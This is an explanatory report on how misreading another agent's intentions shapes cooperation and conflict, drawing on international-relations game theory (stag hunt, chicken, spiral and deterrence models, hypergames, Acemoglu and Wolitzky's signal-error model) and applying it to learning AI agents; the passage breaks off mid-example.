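# How misreading other agents' intentions affects cooperation and conflict among learning agents

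## What it means to misread another agent's intentions

Misperception is a false belief about what another agent wants or means to do. Political scientists have studied it since at least the 1960s, mostly as a cause of war, because governments have to guess at one another's aims from speeches and troop movements and often guess wrong. A learned agent is software whose behaviour comes from training, either as a language model or by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Like governments, learned agents now act on beliefs about what others want. A false belief may lead to a fight nobody wanted, change nothing, or produce cooperation that an accurate belief would have prevented.

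Two countries, A and B, lie on opposite shores of a strait. A sends three ships to repair one of its undersea power cables. B mistakes the ships for the start of an attack on its own cables and sends warships. A, which was only repairing a cable, sees the warships as unprovoked and sends its own, even though both governments would have preferred to keep warships out of the strait.

### Where the error comes in

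The story does not settle what went wrong, and several quite different things could have.

Perhaps B's officers clearly saw the ships' crew splice a cable and still suspected that the repair was a cover for sabotage. In that case, B does not know A's type. A type is a possible kind of agent, defined by preferences or a way of behaving that others cannot see directly. A might be a peaceful type that wants its electricity back, or a hostile type that would cut B's cables given the chance. Mistrust is the probability that B assigns to the hostile type. If that probability is 40 percent, B may remain alarmed even after clearly seeing a repair.

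Or perhaps one captain, while turning, dragged an anchor across B's data cable. B saw the damage correctly but wrongly concluded that A's government had ordered it. This is an accident, or action error, in which an agent does something other than what it intended and others see only the act. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) describes a related case from the late 1880s, in which the agents whose intentions were not carried out were governments. The American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their own people on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were obeying instructions and that the other side's provocations were official policy, so both grew more suspicious.

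In another version, the crew makes the repair correctly, but B's radar operators record it as mine-laying. This is a misread action, or observation error, because B sees a different act from the one A performed. It can lead to a misunderstanding, in which one side doesn't know how the other saw its past actions. A doesn't know that B recorded mine-laying, so it takes B's warships for unprovoked aggression instead of a response.

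Accidents and misread actions are events that can cause misperception, which is a false belief. Mistrust of a peaceful neighbour need not be an error. If four in ten countries that look like A are hostile, then 40 percent is the right estimate of the chance that A is hostile, even if A is in fact harmless. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, points out that a statesman who wrongly judged a rival to be probably aggressive may still have judged the odds well. Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, also separates misperception, which is seeing the present inaccurately, from a forecast that fails. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two, and the fact that no war followed does not show that he misperceived anything.

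The word "misperception" has conflicting meanings in the literature. Stein uses it for a wrong view of another actor's preferences, which he deliberately keeps apart from intentions. When Moscow agreed in 1955 to leave Austria, for example, what mattered to the West was whether West Germany would later rearm, not what the Soviets hoped would happen. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) uses the word for imperfect observation of an adversary's *actions*, and classes uncertainty about preferences or capabilities as "mistrust". It also counts as misperception the case of an Athenian commander who acts more aggressively than Athens' leaders wished, which this report calls an accident. This report uses "misperception" for any false belief about what another agent wants or means to do. Stein concludes that misperception causes conflict only in a narrow range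 of circumstances, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a single misperception can set off a long conflict. These findings don't contradict each other, because Stein's is about preferences and theirs is about actions.

### Four games

Whether a wrong belief changes anything depends on the agents' payoffs. Four small games show most of the possibilities. In each, A and B choose at the same time between cooperating (holding back, conceding) and defecting (arming, attacking, standing firm). The numbers rank each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first. The rankings for the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken follow the payoffs in Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020); the ranking for deadlock follows Stein.

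| Game | Both cooperate | A cooperates, B defects | A defects, B cooperates | Both defect | Dominant strategy | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | None | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | None | One defects while the other cooperates |
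| Deadlock | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | Defect | Both defect |

A dominant strategy is an action that is best whatever the other agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (2 against 1). Arms races are the standard illustration. Both sides would gain from disarming, but neither wants to disarm alone. Defection is also dominant in deadlock, but there both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A player with a dominant strategy can be badly wrong about its opponent and very surprised by the outcome, but Stein points out that it would have acted the same way had it known better.

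A contingent player has no dominant strategy, so its best action depends on what it expects the other player to do. In the stag hunt, named after an example from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and defect if the other defects. The pattern is reversed in chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and each does best to swerve if the other drives on, and to drive on if the other swerves. Stein calls the stag-hunt player a reciprocator and the chicken player an opportunist.

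How much doubt a contingent player can tolerate depends on the sizes of the payoffs, not only their ranking. In Clifton's stag hunt, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 for cooperating alone, 2 for defecting alone and 1 if both defect. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B defecting. Cooperating then earns A 3(1 − *q*) on average, and defecting earns 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, so cooperating is better as long as *q* is below one half. In Clifton's version of chicken, the corresponding payoffs are 0, −1, 1 and −10, the last being a crash. Cooperating there earns −*q* on average and defecting earns (1 − *q*) − 10*q*, so A should give way once *q* exceeds one tenth. A stronger expectation that B will defect therefore pushes A toward defecting in the stag hunt but toward cooperating in chicken.

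An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock have one each. Chicken has three. In two of them one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and in the third both randomise and sometimes crash. The stag hunt has two equilibria, and Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that its players may fail to cooperate even if they understand each other's payoffs perfectly, because each also needs some assurance about which equilibrium the other is heading for.

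A stag hunt in which players can't see each other's types becomes a security dilemma, in which each side would prefer peace but may attack or arm from fear of the other. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, a "normal" player has stag-hunt preferences and a "bad" player always takes the hostile action. If either side's mistrust is high enough, two normal players will both choose hostility. This is the clearest case of avoidable conflict, meaning mutual hostility that would not have occurred had each side read the other correctly. A war in deadlock is not avoidable in this sense, even if the two sides were confused when it began.

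### Two opposite errors

B can misread A by seeing hostility that is absent, the error at the centre of the spiral model, or by missing hostility that is present, the error behind the deterrence model. Both models derive from Jervis's work of the 1970s. Jervis wrote simply of deterrence, and the label "deterrence model" comes from later teaching, including MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*.

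The lecture notes describe both mechanisms. In a spiral, one state punishes another, expecting better behaviour. The target, frightened or angry, becomes more belligerent, so the punisher decides that the punishment was too mild and increases it. The deterrence model requires a misperception on each side. One state makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the other concludes that its threats worked and makes further demands. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the aggressor does not believe it and goes too far, and war follows.

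B's best policy depends on A's type, which B cannot see. Firmness stops an aggressor but frightens a peaceful neighbour, while reassurance ends a spiral but emboldens an aggressor. Suppose B calls its warships home and proposes talks. That is the right choice if A was mending a cable, but if A was probing B's defences, it learns that three ships are enough to make B retreat. Jervis argued in 1968 that spiral theorists and advocates of deterrence disagreed about Soviet intentions, not about general theories of international politics. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, sometimes either firmness or conciliation works, and sometimes neither does. The choice is critical when one works and the other makes things worse.

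Officials often feel that they are playing safe when they treat a doubtful state as hostile, and Jervis grants that the arithmetic may favour them. Let *h* be the probability that A is hostile, *S* the harm from a needless spiral and *E* the harm from trusting an aggressor. If suspicion of a peaceful A always starts a spiral and trust in a hostile A always ends badly, suspicion does less expected harm whenever (1 − *h*)*S* is less than *hE*. If *E* is nine times *S*, the break-even point is a 10 percent chance of hostility. But the result depends on the estimate of *S*. In a 1988 article, Jervis reports an argument by Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defense, that America should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Russians turned out to be peaceful the only loss would be money. That argument sets *S* at the price of the weapons and leaves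 out their effect on Russian fears. Jervis recommends a policy that mixes threats with credible reassurance, so that it will not fail disastrously if its assumption about the other side is wrong. He concedes that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

A series of escalating moves also doesn't prove that anyone misread the other side's intentions. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War and that Britain and France blundered into it by answering each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start. The same sequence of moves fits both accounts. Jervis doubts that misreading was decisive even in the two world wars that inspired the models. He argues that war with Hitler would have come no matter how well the two sides had understood each other, and that the misjudgements of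 intentions in July 1914 were probably not crucial.

### How a learned agent comes to hold a view of another's goals

Suppose B now hands its coastguard over to a learned agent. The agent may contain an explicit opponent model, which is an internal representation of another agent's goals, policy or way of learning, whether that other agent is a rival or a partner. B's agent would use the model to predict A's next move and then search for its own best reply. If it sent warships against a repair crew, an engineer could in principle find the faulty estimate, such as too high a probability that the crew were saboteurs.

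Reinforcement learning can also produce an agent with no such component. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish explicit predictions of others' behaviour from predictions that are only implicit in how a strategy has adapted to other agents' strategies. If, throughout training, ships stopped over B's cables only when an attack was coming, B will send warships whenever ships stop there. Its network may have formed an internal representation of what the other side is about to do, or it may have learned little more than to respond to stopped ships with warships. Either way, B acts as if it believed A were hostile. "False belief" is then shorthand for a mismatch between the opponents B trained with and the one it has met.

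A language model may write out its reasoning before it acts, including a plain statement that the repair looks like a cover for sabotage. This makes the supposed misperception easy to find, but the written reason may not be what produced the decision.

Researchers on cooperation among AI systems took up this question because they expect such systems to deal directly with one another on behalf of people whose interests differ. In a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, Clifton lists the ability to model other agents among the things that machine intelligence may change, and warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the parties. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding others first among four capabilities needed for cooperation. They give the example of two researchers who would both be happiest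 working together on one problem. If one does not know the other's preference, they may pick different problems, and both lose even though neither is hostile. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name private information as one source of both miscoordination and conflict, and add that making each system faithful to its own principal will not prevent conflict between principals who want different things.

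Understanding the other agent better does not always help cooperation, however. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two agents who play a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If each knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on through as many levels as there are rounds, both defect from the first round. With fewer levels of mutual knowledge, they cannot extend this reasoning back to the first round, and cooperation remains possible.

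## One-shot games in which a player is wrong about the other's preferences

Historians and political scientists often show that a government misread its rival before a war, and then treat the misreading as a cause of the war. Stein attacked this inference in a 1982 article, "When Misperception Matters", which he later expanded into a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate*. He asks what the government would have done had it known its rival's true preferences. If it would have done the same thing, even a serious misreading did not cause the war.

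In some situations, A is unlikely to misread B's preferences, or misreading them makes no difference. If B's actions don't affect A's payoffs, A's beliefs about B don't matter. If their interests are strictly opposed, B's ranking of outcomes is the reverse of A's, so A can hardly get it wrong once it recognises the situation. Leaders who see only one option will take it whatever they think of the other side.

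In the remaining games, where the players' interests are partly shared, the effect of A's error about B depends on whether A has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever B does. If A has one, the error can change what A expects but not what A does. A player has a dominant strategy in 12 of the 24 ways it can rank the four outcomes of a two-by-two game.

Stein's main example is the crisis between the United States and Japan in 1940–41, which the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing classed as deadlock. Each government preferred war to compromise. The American government may have expected Japan to back down, but it would have stood firm even if it had known that Japan would not. Similarly, the strength of America's reaction to the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan surprised the Soviet leadership, but Stein thinks regional politics had already settled the decision to invade.

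The only beliefs that affect a contingent player's action are those about what the other player will *do*. Suppose A has stag-hunt preferences and mistakes B, who has prisoner's dilemma preferences, for a deadlock player. A is wrong about whether B would like mutual disarmament, but both types of player always defect, so A should defect in either case.

### Four worked examples

The examples use the rankings from the four games already described (4 is best, 1 is worst, A's rank comes first), except that A and B may now be different kinds of player. When a stag-hunt player A meets a prisoner's dilemma player B, the game looks like this:

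| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

B does better by defecting in both rows. A does best to match whatever B does. In each example below, only A is mistaken.

| A's preferences | B's preferences | A takes B for | Result | Result if A had read B correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | A chicken player | Both defect (2, 2) | Both defect (2, 2) |
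| Stag hunt | Stag hunt | A prisoner's dilemma player | Both defect (2, 2) | Both can cooperate (4, 4) |
| Chicken | Chicken | A prisoner's dilemma player | A yields, B stands firm (2, 4) | Either may yield, or they may clash (1, 1) |
| Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | A stag-hunt player | A cooperates, B defects (1, 4) | Both defect (2, 2) |

A player's mistake about the other's preferences sometimes doesn't change the outcome. For example, player A has prisoner's dilemma preferences and wrongly thinks that player B has chicken preferences and will therefore give way rather than crash. A defects, expecting its best outcome, but B defects too and both get 2. If A had known B's true preferences, it would have expected 2 and still defected.

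**Avoidable conflict.** Two stag-hunt players could each get 4 by cooperating, but A wrongly believes that it is in the mixed game shown above, where B always defects. A therefore defects, expecting to get 2 instead of 1. If B knows what A believes, or can respond to A's move, B defects as well and both get 2. If they move at the same time and B doesn't know that A mistrusts it, B may cooperate and get 1 while A gets 3.

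In a game of chicken, player A wrongly believes that B will never yield, so A yields, expecting a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 it would get from a crash. This rules out a crash whatever B does. Had A read B correctly, the two might have reached the equilibrium in which both randomise. With Clifton's payoffs, in which a crash gives each player −10, each then stands firm one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred and each averages −0.1. After A's mistake, A gets −1 and B gets 1. The mistake removes the risk of a crash but leaves A worse off. Stein calls a player who makes this mistake an "unknowing altruist".

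A player with stag-hunt preferences (A) can be exploited if it trusts a player with prisoner's dilemma preferences (B). A cooperates, hoping for a payoff of 4, but B defects and A gets 1. If A had known B's preferences, both would have defected. A's error prevents mutual defection, but only because A doesn't defend itself.

Stein found another way for a contingent player to cause avoidable mutual defection, in which an opportunist mistakes a reciprocator for someone who will always give in. He suggests that Germany made this mistake about Britain in July 1914, as did North Korea when it invaded the South in 1950 and the Soviet Union when it put missiles in Cuba. Deterrence can therefore fail because a rival looks softer than it is, as well as because it looks harder, as with the two stag-hunt players. But when an opportunist and a reciprocator move at the same time, their game has no equilibrium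 unless they randomise, so whether their conflict is avoidable depends on the order of moves. If Germany moves first and knows that Britain will answer in kind, Germany does best to hold back.

Being wrong about a reciprocator can also help. If one stag-hunt player wrongly believes that another will cooperate no matter what, it cooperates, and both get 4.

### When both players are wrong

Stein sorts cases where both players misread each other by who has a dominant strategy. If both players have one and each thinks the other does not, the outcome doesn't change. If neither has one and each thinks the other does, Stein expects each to defer to the other, which helps them coordinate. In his account, avoidable war arises only when one player has a dominant strategy, the other does not, and each assumes the other is like itself.

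Suppose A has prisoner's dilemma preferences and B has chicken preferences. B thinks A has chicken preferences too, so it stands firm to make A yield. A thinks B's choice is already fixed, so it sees no point in signalling that A itself will never yield, and B's firmness seems to confirm A's view. Both defect, which gives A its second-worst outcome (rank 2) and B its worst (rank 1). If B had understood A's preferences, it would have yielded, giving A its best outcome (rank 4) and B its second-worst (rank 2).

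Stein is too optimistic about two players who both lack a dominant strategy. His expectation holds in chicken, where two players who each think that the other will never yield both yield and get 3. But if two stag-hunt players each think that the other will always defect, both defect and get 2 instead of 4. Each player's own mistake is enough to make it defect, so neither needs to anticipate the other's. This mutual fear is central to the security dilemma. By Stein's analysis of one-sided errors, the result is an avoidable war, so two of his three combinations can produce one.

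Stein also considers which players would want to be misread. A reciprocator does not want an opportunist to think that it will capitulate, or another reciprocator to think that it is an aggressor, so it has good reason to make its preferences known. Players are tempted to deceive in chicken, where A gains if B believes that A will never yield. Stein suggests that the Cuban missile crisis may have ended this way, with the Soviets withdrawing their missiles because they wrongly believed that the United States was prepared to go to war. He concludes that players deceive to avoid conflict, not to cause it.

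Some deceivers act for their own gain. In the exploitation example, B raises its outcome from rank 2 to rank 4 by passing as a reciprocator. Stein's historical example of misplaced trust is Neville Chamberlain, who in 1938 believed Hitler's assurances that he had made his last demands. The deception averted war that year, but a table for a single play cannot show that war came a year later.

### Crises and wars

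In *Conflict among Nations* (1977), Snyder and Diesing reduced all the crises they analysed to nine games, including prisoner's dilemma, chicken and deadlock. According to *The Deterrence Project*, a description of their research archive, they wrote up thirteen crises in depth. They never fully developed their study of the American-Japanese crisis, which Stein uses to illustrate deadlock.

Stein supposed that players know their own preferences and know that these nine games are the only possibilities. He asked whether a player could confuse two of the games in a way that changed its action. One of the two players never makes this mistake, because it either recognises the game from its own ranking of the outcomes or has a dominant strategy in all the games it might confuse. For example, it cannot tell prisoner's dilemma from "called bluff", in which its opponent has chicken preferences, but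 it defects in both.

The other player may choose badly if it misreads its opponent. It has chicken preferences in four of the games. One is chicken itself, and in the other three its opponent always stands firm. If it mistakes chicken for one of those three, it yields when it might have held out, and no clash occurs. If it mistakes one of those three for chicken, it may hold out for a concession that will never come. Stein expects it to yield once it sees that its opponent won't, and he blames any war on its obstinacy as well as its error. He finds that misperception makes conflict worse only between allies, as when a weaker ally thinks itself the equal of a stronger one and forfeits the stronger ally's protection.

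This reassuring result depends heavily on which games are on the list. None of the nine contains a reciprocator, so the list omits the stag hunt, which is the clearest case of avoidable conflict. The result also depends on the players knowing the list, because this rules out most of the mistakes they could otherwise make. Stein grants that other games may capture real crises.

His more general conclusion, which doesn't depend on the list, is that finding a misperception before a war doesn't show that it caused the war. War can be an equilibrium even between states that understand each other perfectly. An error can also lead to conflict where full knowledge would have led to cooperation, or the reverse, so scholars who study only the crises that ended in war will miss the wars that errors prevented.

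It is harder to say how often an error matters. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (Zwillinger and San Clemente, 2023) examines all 78 distinct two-by-two games in which players rank the outcomes without ties. It assumes that one player swaps two adjacent ranks in the opponent's preferences, and that the opponent knows about this mistaken belief. According to the paper's table, the error leaves the mistaken player's payoff unchanged in 44 games and lowers it by an average of 1.87 rank points in the other 34. These figures are rough, because the concluding remarks list the prisoner's dilemma among the games where the error lowers the payoff. That is impossible, since both players in that game do best by defecting whatever the other does.

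The number of games in which misperception can cause conflict does not show how often it does so in real crises. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, objected to Stein that misperception may lead to war only under a narrow range of theoretical conditions, but that those conditions may occur quite often. Van Evera, in his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, accepts that misperception sometimes keeps the peace, because insecure states that don't know how insecure they are may refrain from wars they would otherwise start. But he judges that misperception more often raises the risk of war.

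### Errors about strength and about third parties

Levy also objects that the ranks in a payoff table mix what a state wants with what it can do, because how much a state likes the prospect of war depends on its chance of winning and on the likely losses. Stein concedes in a footnote that preferences reflect an assessment of capabilities. This damages his analysis more than he acknowledges, because a government that misjudges capabilities can be wrong about its *own* payoffs.

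Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 10 to each of them. A compromise would give each 5, and a war would reduce each state's payoff by 4. If A has an even chance of winning, war is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to it, so compromise is much better. If A believes that its chance is 95 percent, war seems to be worth 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, and A prefers it to compromise. A may then think that standing firm is its dominant strategy. A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict its opponent correctly, but it can be wrong about which strategy is dominant if it misjudges its own payoffs. A could therefore know B's preferences perfectly and still start a war that it would regret.

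Levy considers misjudged military strength the error most likely to be critical in leading to war, although leaders must also think that the gains would exceed the losses. He treats errors about third states separately. A government may attack because it expects a war to stay local, or because it counts on allies who then fail to come. Germany's misreading of Britain in 1914, which Stein treats as a two-player game, fits this category better, since Britain was not a party to the original quarrel. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* describes later work by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, which shows that states unaware of each other's secret allies can both overestimate their relative strength, even if both reason well.

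At the end of his article, Levy says the errors most likely to lead to war are overconfidence in one's own forces and underestimating the chance of foreign intervention and the costs of fighting. None of these is an error about what the adversary wants. He and Stein are largely discussing different mistakes, so they disagree less than they seem to.

Evidence about either kind of mistake is hard to interpret. In figures Levy cites from J. David Singer and Melvin Small, the side that started the war lost in 30 to 35 percent of interstate wars since 1816. These defeats suggest overconfidence, but Stein points out that a state that gambles on a small chance of victory and loses has not necessarily miscalculated. Levy adds that a crisis may produce both a false belief in an enemy's hostility and a pre-emptive strike, in which case the belief did not cause the war.

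### Hypergames

Stein's diagrams put the game a player perceives next to the actual one. In 1977 Bennett published a formal language for such situations, the hypergame. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a collection of games, one for each player. Each game lists the participants, their possible actions and their rankings of the outcomes, all as that player sees them. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see a different game, while in a second-level hypergame at least one does. A pair of actions is an equilibrium of a first-level hypergame if it is an equilibrium in each player's own game.

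This definition separates lasting errors from temporary ones. Suppose a stag-hunt player wrongly takes another for a prisoner's dilemma player. The game it believes it is playing has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The game the other player sees has two, mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium the two games share, and when it happens, the mistaken player sees what it predicted, so the outcome doesn't correct its error.

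When a stag-hunt player trusts a prisoner's dilemma player, mutual defection is again the only shared equilibrium. In the worked example, A is exploited because it aims for mutual cooperation, which is an equilibrium only in its own game. The exploitation is not an equilibrium, and it gives A reason to think again. *hypergames 101*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong, calls an equilibrium "hypergame-preserving" if all players perceive it as one, and "hypergame-destroying" if some of them learn something unexpected from it. Misplaced suspicion tends to persist, and the chicken player who yields needlessly never learns of its mistake either. A player whose trust is misplaced tends to discover the mistake, but only after being exploited.

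Hypergames can also describe errors about what the other side can do. Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know that scissors exists, and compare it to a well-known 1979 hypergame analysis of the fall of France. Analysts first used the method to explain conflicts after they had happened. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) adapts it to software agents, with a logic-based language for describing the game each agent believes it is playing.

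### One play, certain beliefs, ranked payoffs

In Stein's games, players who are wrong about the other's preferences are sure they are right. This is a plausible description of people. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found the same overconfidence in them as in the general public, although two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

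Stein can also work with rankings alone because the players are certain. Once a contingent player is in doubt, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. In Clifton's stag hunt, A should cooperate as long as it puts the chance of B defecting below one half, so mistaking a 10 percent chance for 40 percent doesn't change A's choice. If the payoff for cooperating alone is lowered from 0 to −7, the ranking stays the same, but A should cooperate only if the chance is below one ninth, and the same mistake leads to conflict. Such mistakes still don't affect the choice of a player with a dominant strategy, because an action that is best against each of B's moves is best against any mixture of them.

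When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, misperception can affect even a player whom it could not affect in a single play. If we treat the ranks as amounts, and B starts by cooperating and then copies A's previous move, A earns 9 over three rounds by always cooperating and 8 by always defecting. The gap grows with more rounds. But if B always defects, A does better by defecting. A is now a contingent player, because A's best course depends on what kind of player B is.

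Stein thought that misperception matters *less* in a sequence of moves, because a player can respond to what the other has just done. On his account, an error there matters only if the player's choice depends on how the other will respond next and the other's future preferences differ from those reflected in its past choices. But past choices don't always reveal preferences, because a stag-hunt player who fears that the other will defect defects just as a prisoner's dilemma player would.

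Zwillinger and San Clemente reproduce payoffs from Steven Brams's analysis of the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81, in which President Carter was wrong about Ayatollah Khomeini's preferences. Carter has a dominant strategy in these tables, and Khomeini's best reply to it is the same under his true preferences as under the ones Carter imagined. In a single simultaneous play, Carter should therefore have expected the same outcome despite his error. The crisis did not go as he expected, so the explanation must lie in something that the single play leaves out, such as later moves and countermoves.

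All of these assumptions fail for learning agents that meet repeatedly. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer dominant. A reinforcement learner trains on numerical rewards, so the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. It has to estimate its own payoffs from experience, so it can be wrong about them, as Levy's overconfident governments are. If its opponent is also learning, the opponent's past behaviour may not predict its future behaviour well.

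More experience doesn't necessarily correct the error. In *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games*, Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues (2024) studied players who are certain of a wrong payoff table. In each round, the players choose an equilibrium of the game they believe they are playing, receive the true payoffs and write these into their tables. The process ends when no player wants to change strategy given their current table, which may still be wrong. Suppose two stag-hunt players believe that mutual cooperation pays 2.5 when it really pays 4. Defecting alone pays 3, so both think that defection is dominant. Both defect, and each receives the 2 they expected. Because they never try mutual cooperation, they don't learn what it really pays.

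## How one misread action can lock two peaceful sides into conflict

Stein's players are wrong about each other before the game begins. Two sides can also start with accurate beliefs and lose trust because one misreads a single act. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of how this happens, both sides would prefer peace and both reason soundly, yet one faulty observation can leave them in conflict permanently. Whether they recover depends largely on whether the side that acted learns how the other side saw its act.

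### How much mistrust peace can survive

Suppose A and B, the two countries on the strait, can each act peacefully or with hostility. As before, each is either a normal player, with stag-hunt preferences, or a bad one, which is always hostile. A normal player gets 1 if both act peacefully and 0 if both are hostile. It gets *g*, the first-strike advantage, if it alone is hostile, and −*l* if it alone is peaceful, where *l* is the second-strike disadvantage. A stag hunt requires *g* to be less than 1 and *l* to be greater than 0.

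Let *m*, which both sides know, be each side's mistrust of the other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky trace mistrust mainly to past violence. They cite Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol's finding that African regions with more conflict between 1400 and 1700 have had more conflict since independence and have less trust today. The values of *g* and *l* depend on factors such as geography and military technology, which can favour the attacker or the defender.

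If A and B move at the same time and A expects a normal B to be peaceful, A earns (1 − *m*) − *ml* on average by being peaceful and (1 − *m*)*g* by being hostile. Peace is at least as good for A when

(1 − *m*)(1 − *g*) ≥ *ml*, or *m* ≤ (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*).

With *g* = *l* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If both sides' mistrust is below the threshold, peace is possible but not certain, because mutual hostility is also an equilibrium. If either side's mistrust is above it, both are hostile. Even if everyone knows that A is normal, A will be hostile if its mistrust of B is above the threshold, and B will be hostile because it expects A to be.

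### Why taking turns can help

Suppose A moves first and B responds to what it sees. B always recognises a hostile act, but it mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one with probability *p*. For example, when A repairs its cable, B's radar operators record mine-laying in a fraction *p* of cases. Little is known about the size of *p* in practice. Acemoglu and Wolitzky guess that it is higher between groups with little shared history, and in covert or cyber operations, which are hard to observe.

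Suppose also that a normal B answers in kind, so that it is peaceful if it sees a peaceful act and hostile if it sees a hostile one. If A is hostile, B will be too, and A gets 0. If A is peaceful, it gets 1 only if B is normal and reads the act correctly, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). Otherwise A gets −*l*. A peaceful act is therefore worth the risk when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*) ≥ *l*/(1 + *l*), or *m* ≤ 1 − *l*/((1 − *p*)(1 + *l*)).

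With *g* = *l* = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.67 without misreading, 0.66 at *p* = 0.02 and 0.65 at *p* = 0.05. All three are higher than the 0.5 threshold for simultaneous moves, so peace can be A's better choice even when A trusts B less.

Taking turns helps because it removes the temptation to strike first. When both sides move at once, a hostile A may catch a peaceful B off guard and earn *g*. When B sees A's move before responding, it answers hostility with hostility, so A can no longer earn *g*. But A then risks B misreading a peaceful act. Taking turns makes peace easier to sustain as long as *p* is below *g*/(1 + *l*), which is one third in this example. If misreading is more common than that, taking turns makes peace harder to sustain.

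Taking turns also removes much of the coordination problem in the stag hunt. Suppose B expects even a normal A to be hostile. A can still act peacefully, and B will probably see this. Since bad players are never peaceful, B then knows that A is normal and responds peacefully. So when A's mistrust is below the sequential threshold, mutual hostility between normal players is no longer an equilibrium.

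B may still misread the act. All bad players look hostile, and so does a fraction *p* of normal players acting peacefully, so after seeing what looks like hostility, B puts the probability that A is bad at *m*/(*m* + (1 − *m*)*p*). If *m* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.02, this is 0.1/0.118, or about 0.85. A single report from a fairly reliable radar has raised B's estimate that A is bad from 10 to 85 percent. B responds with hostility if this estimate is above 0.5. The threshold is the same as for simultaneous moves because in both cases B must choose without being sure what A has done.

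If the radar's error rate is one in nine, B's estimate after a hostile report is exactly 0.5. Above that rate, B disregards the report and stays peaceful. Below it, B believes the report and is hostile, so the chance of a needless clash between two normal players equals the error rate, *p*. A clash is therefore most likely when the error rate is just below one in nine, or about 11 percent. Improving the radar from 15 percent errors to 10 percent makes a clash more likely, while improving it from 10 percent to 2 percent makes one less likely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit James Fearon's 2020 working paper *Coups, Police Shootings, and Nuclear War* with this effect, which they call "so-so signals are worst". But a very poor radar leaves B defenceless against a bad A, because B disregards its hostile reports.

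### When both sides know about the error

A single play ends after one clash, so Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat the game indefinitely to see what happens next. A moves first in odd rounds and B in even ones. Neither side's type changes, and each error is independent of the others. Each side cares only about its payoff in the current round. The examples below keep *g* = *l* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, and assume that both sides are in fact normal.

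In the most hopeful version, both sides learn how B saw A's act. In round 1, A mends its cable and B's radar records mine-laying. At *p* = 0.02, B then puts the chance that A is bad at 0.85. It sends warships, and it is hostile again when it moves first in round 2. But A knows what the radar recorded and would expect even a normal B to react this way, so A's own mistrust stays at 0.1.

A therefore acts peacefully again in round 3. B has a 98 percent chance of reading this act correctly, and if it does, it knows that A is normal. If B misreads the act, A tries again in round 5. The chance that B still mistrusts A is 2 percent after round 3 and 0.04 percent after round 5. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players who start below the sequential threshold eventually reach lasting peace with probability 1.

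### When only one side knows

A government seldom knows whether a rival regards its military budget as normal or provocative, or whether the rival blames a border skirmish on a reckless lieutenant or on a change of policy. So in the next version of the model, only B knows what B saw.

Round 1 begins as before. A mends its cable, B records mine-laying, and B's estimate that A is bad rises to 0.85.

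In round 2, B moves first and sends warships. A sees them but doesn't know about the radar error, so it considers three explanations. B may be bad, B may be a normal player that misread A in round 1, or B may have acted peacefully in round 2 and A misread it. If B is normal, at least one of two readings must have been wrong, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396. A's estimate that B is bad is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0396), or about 0.74. This is above the threshold of 0.66, so A is hostile in round 3.

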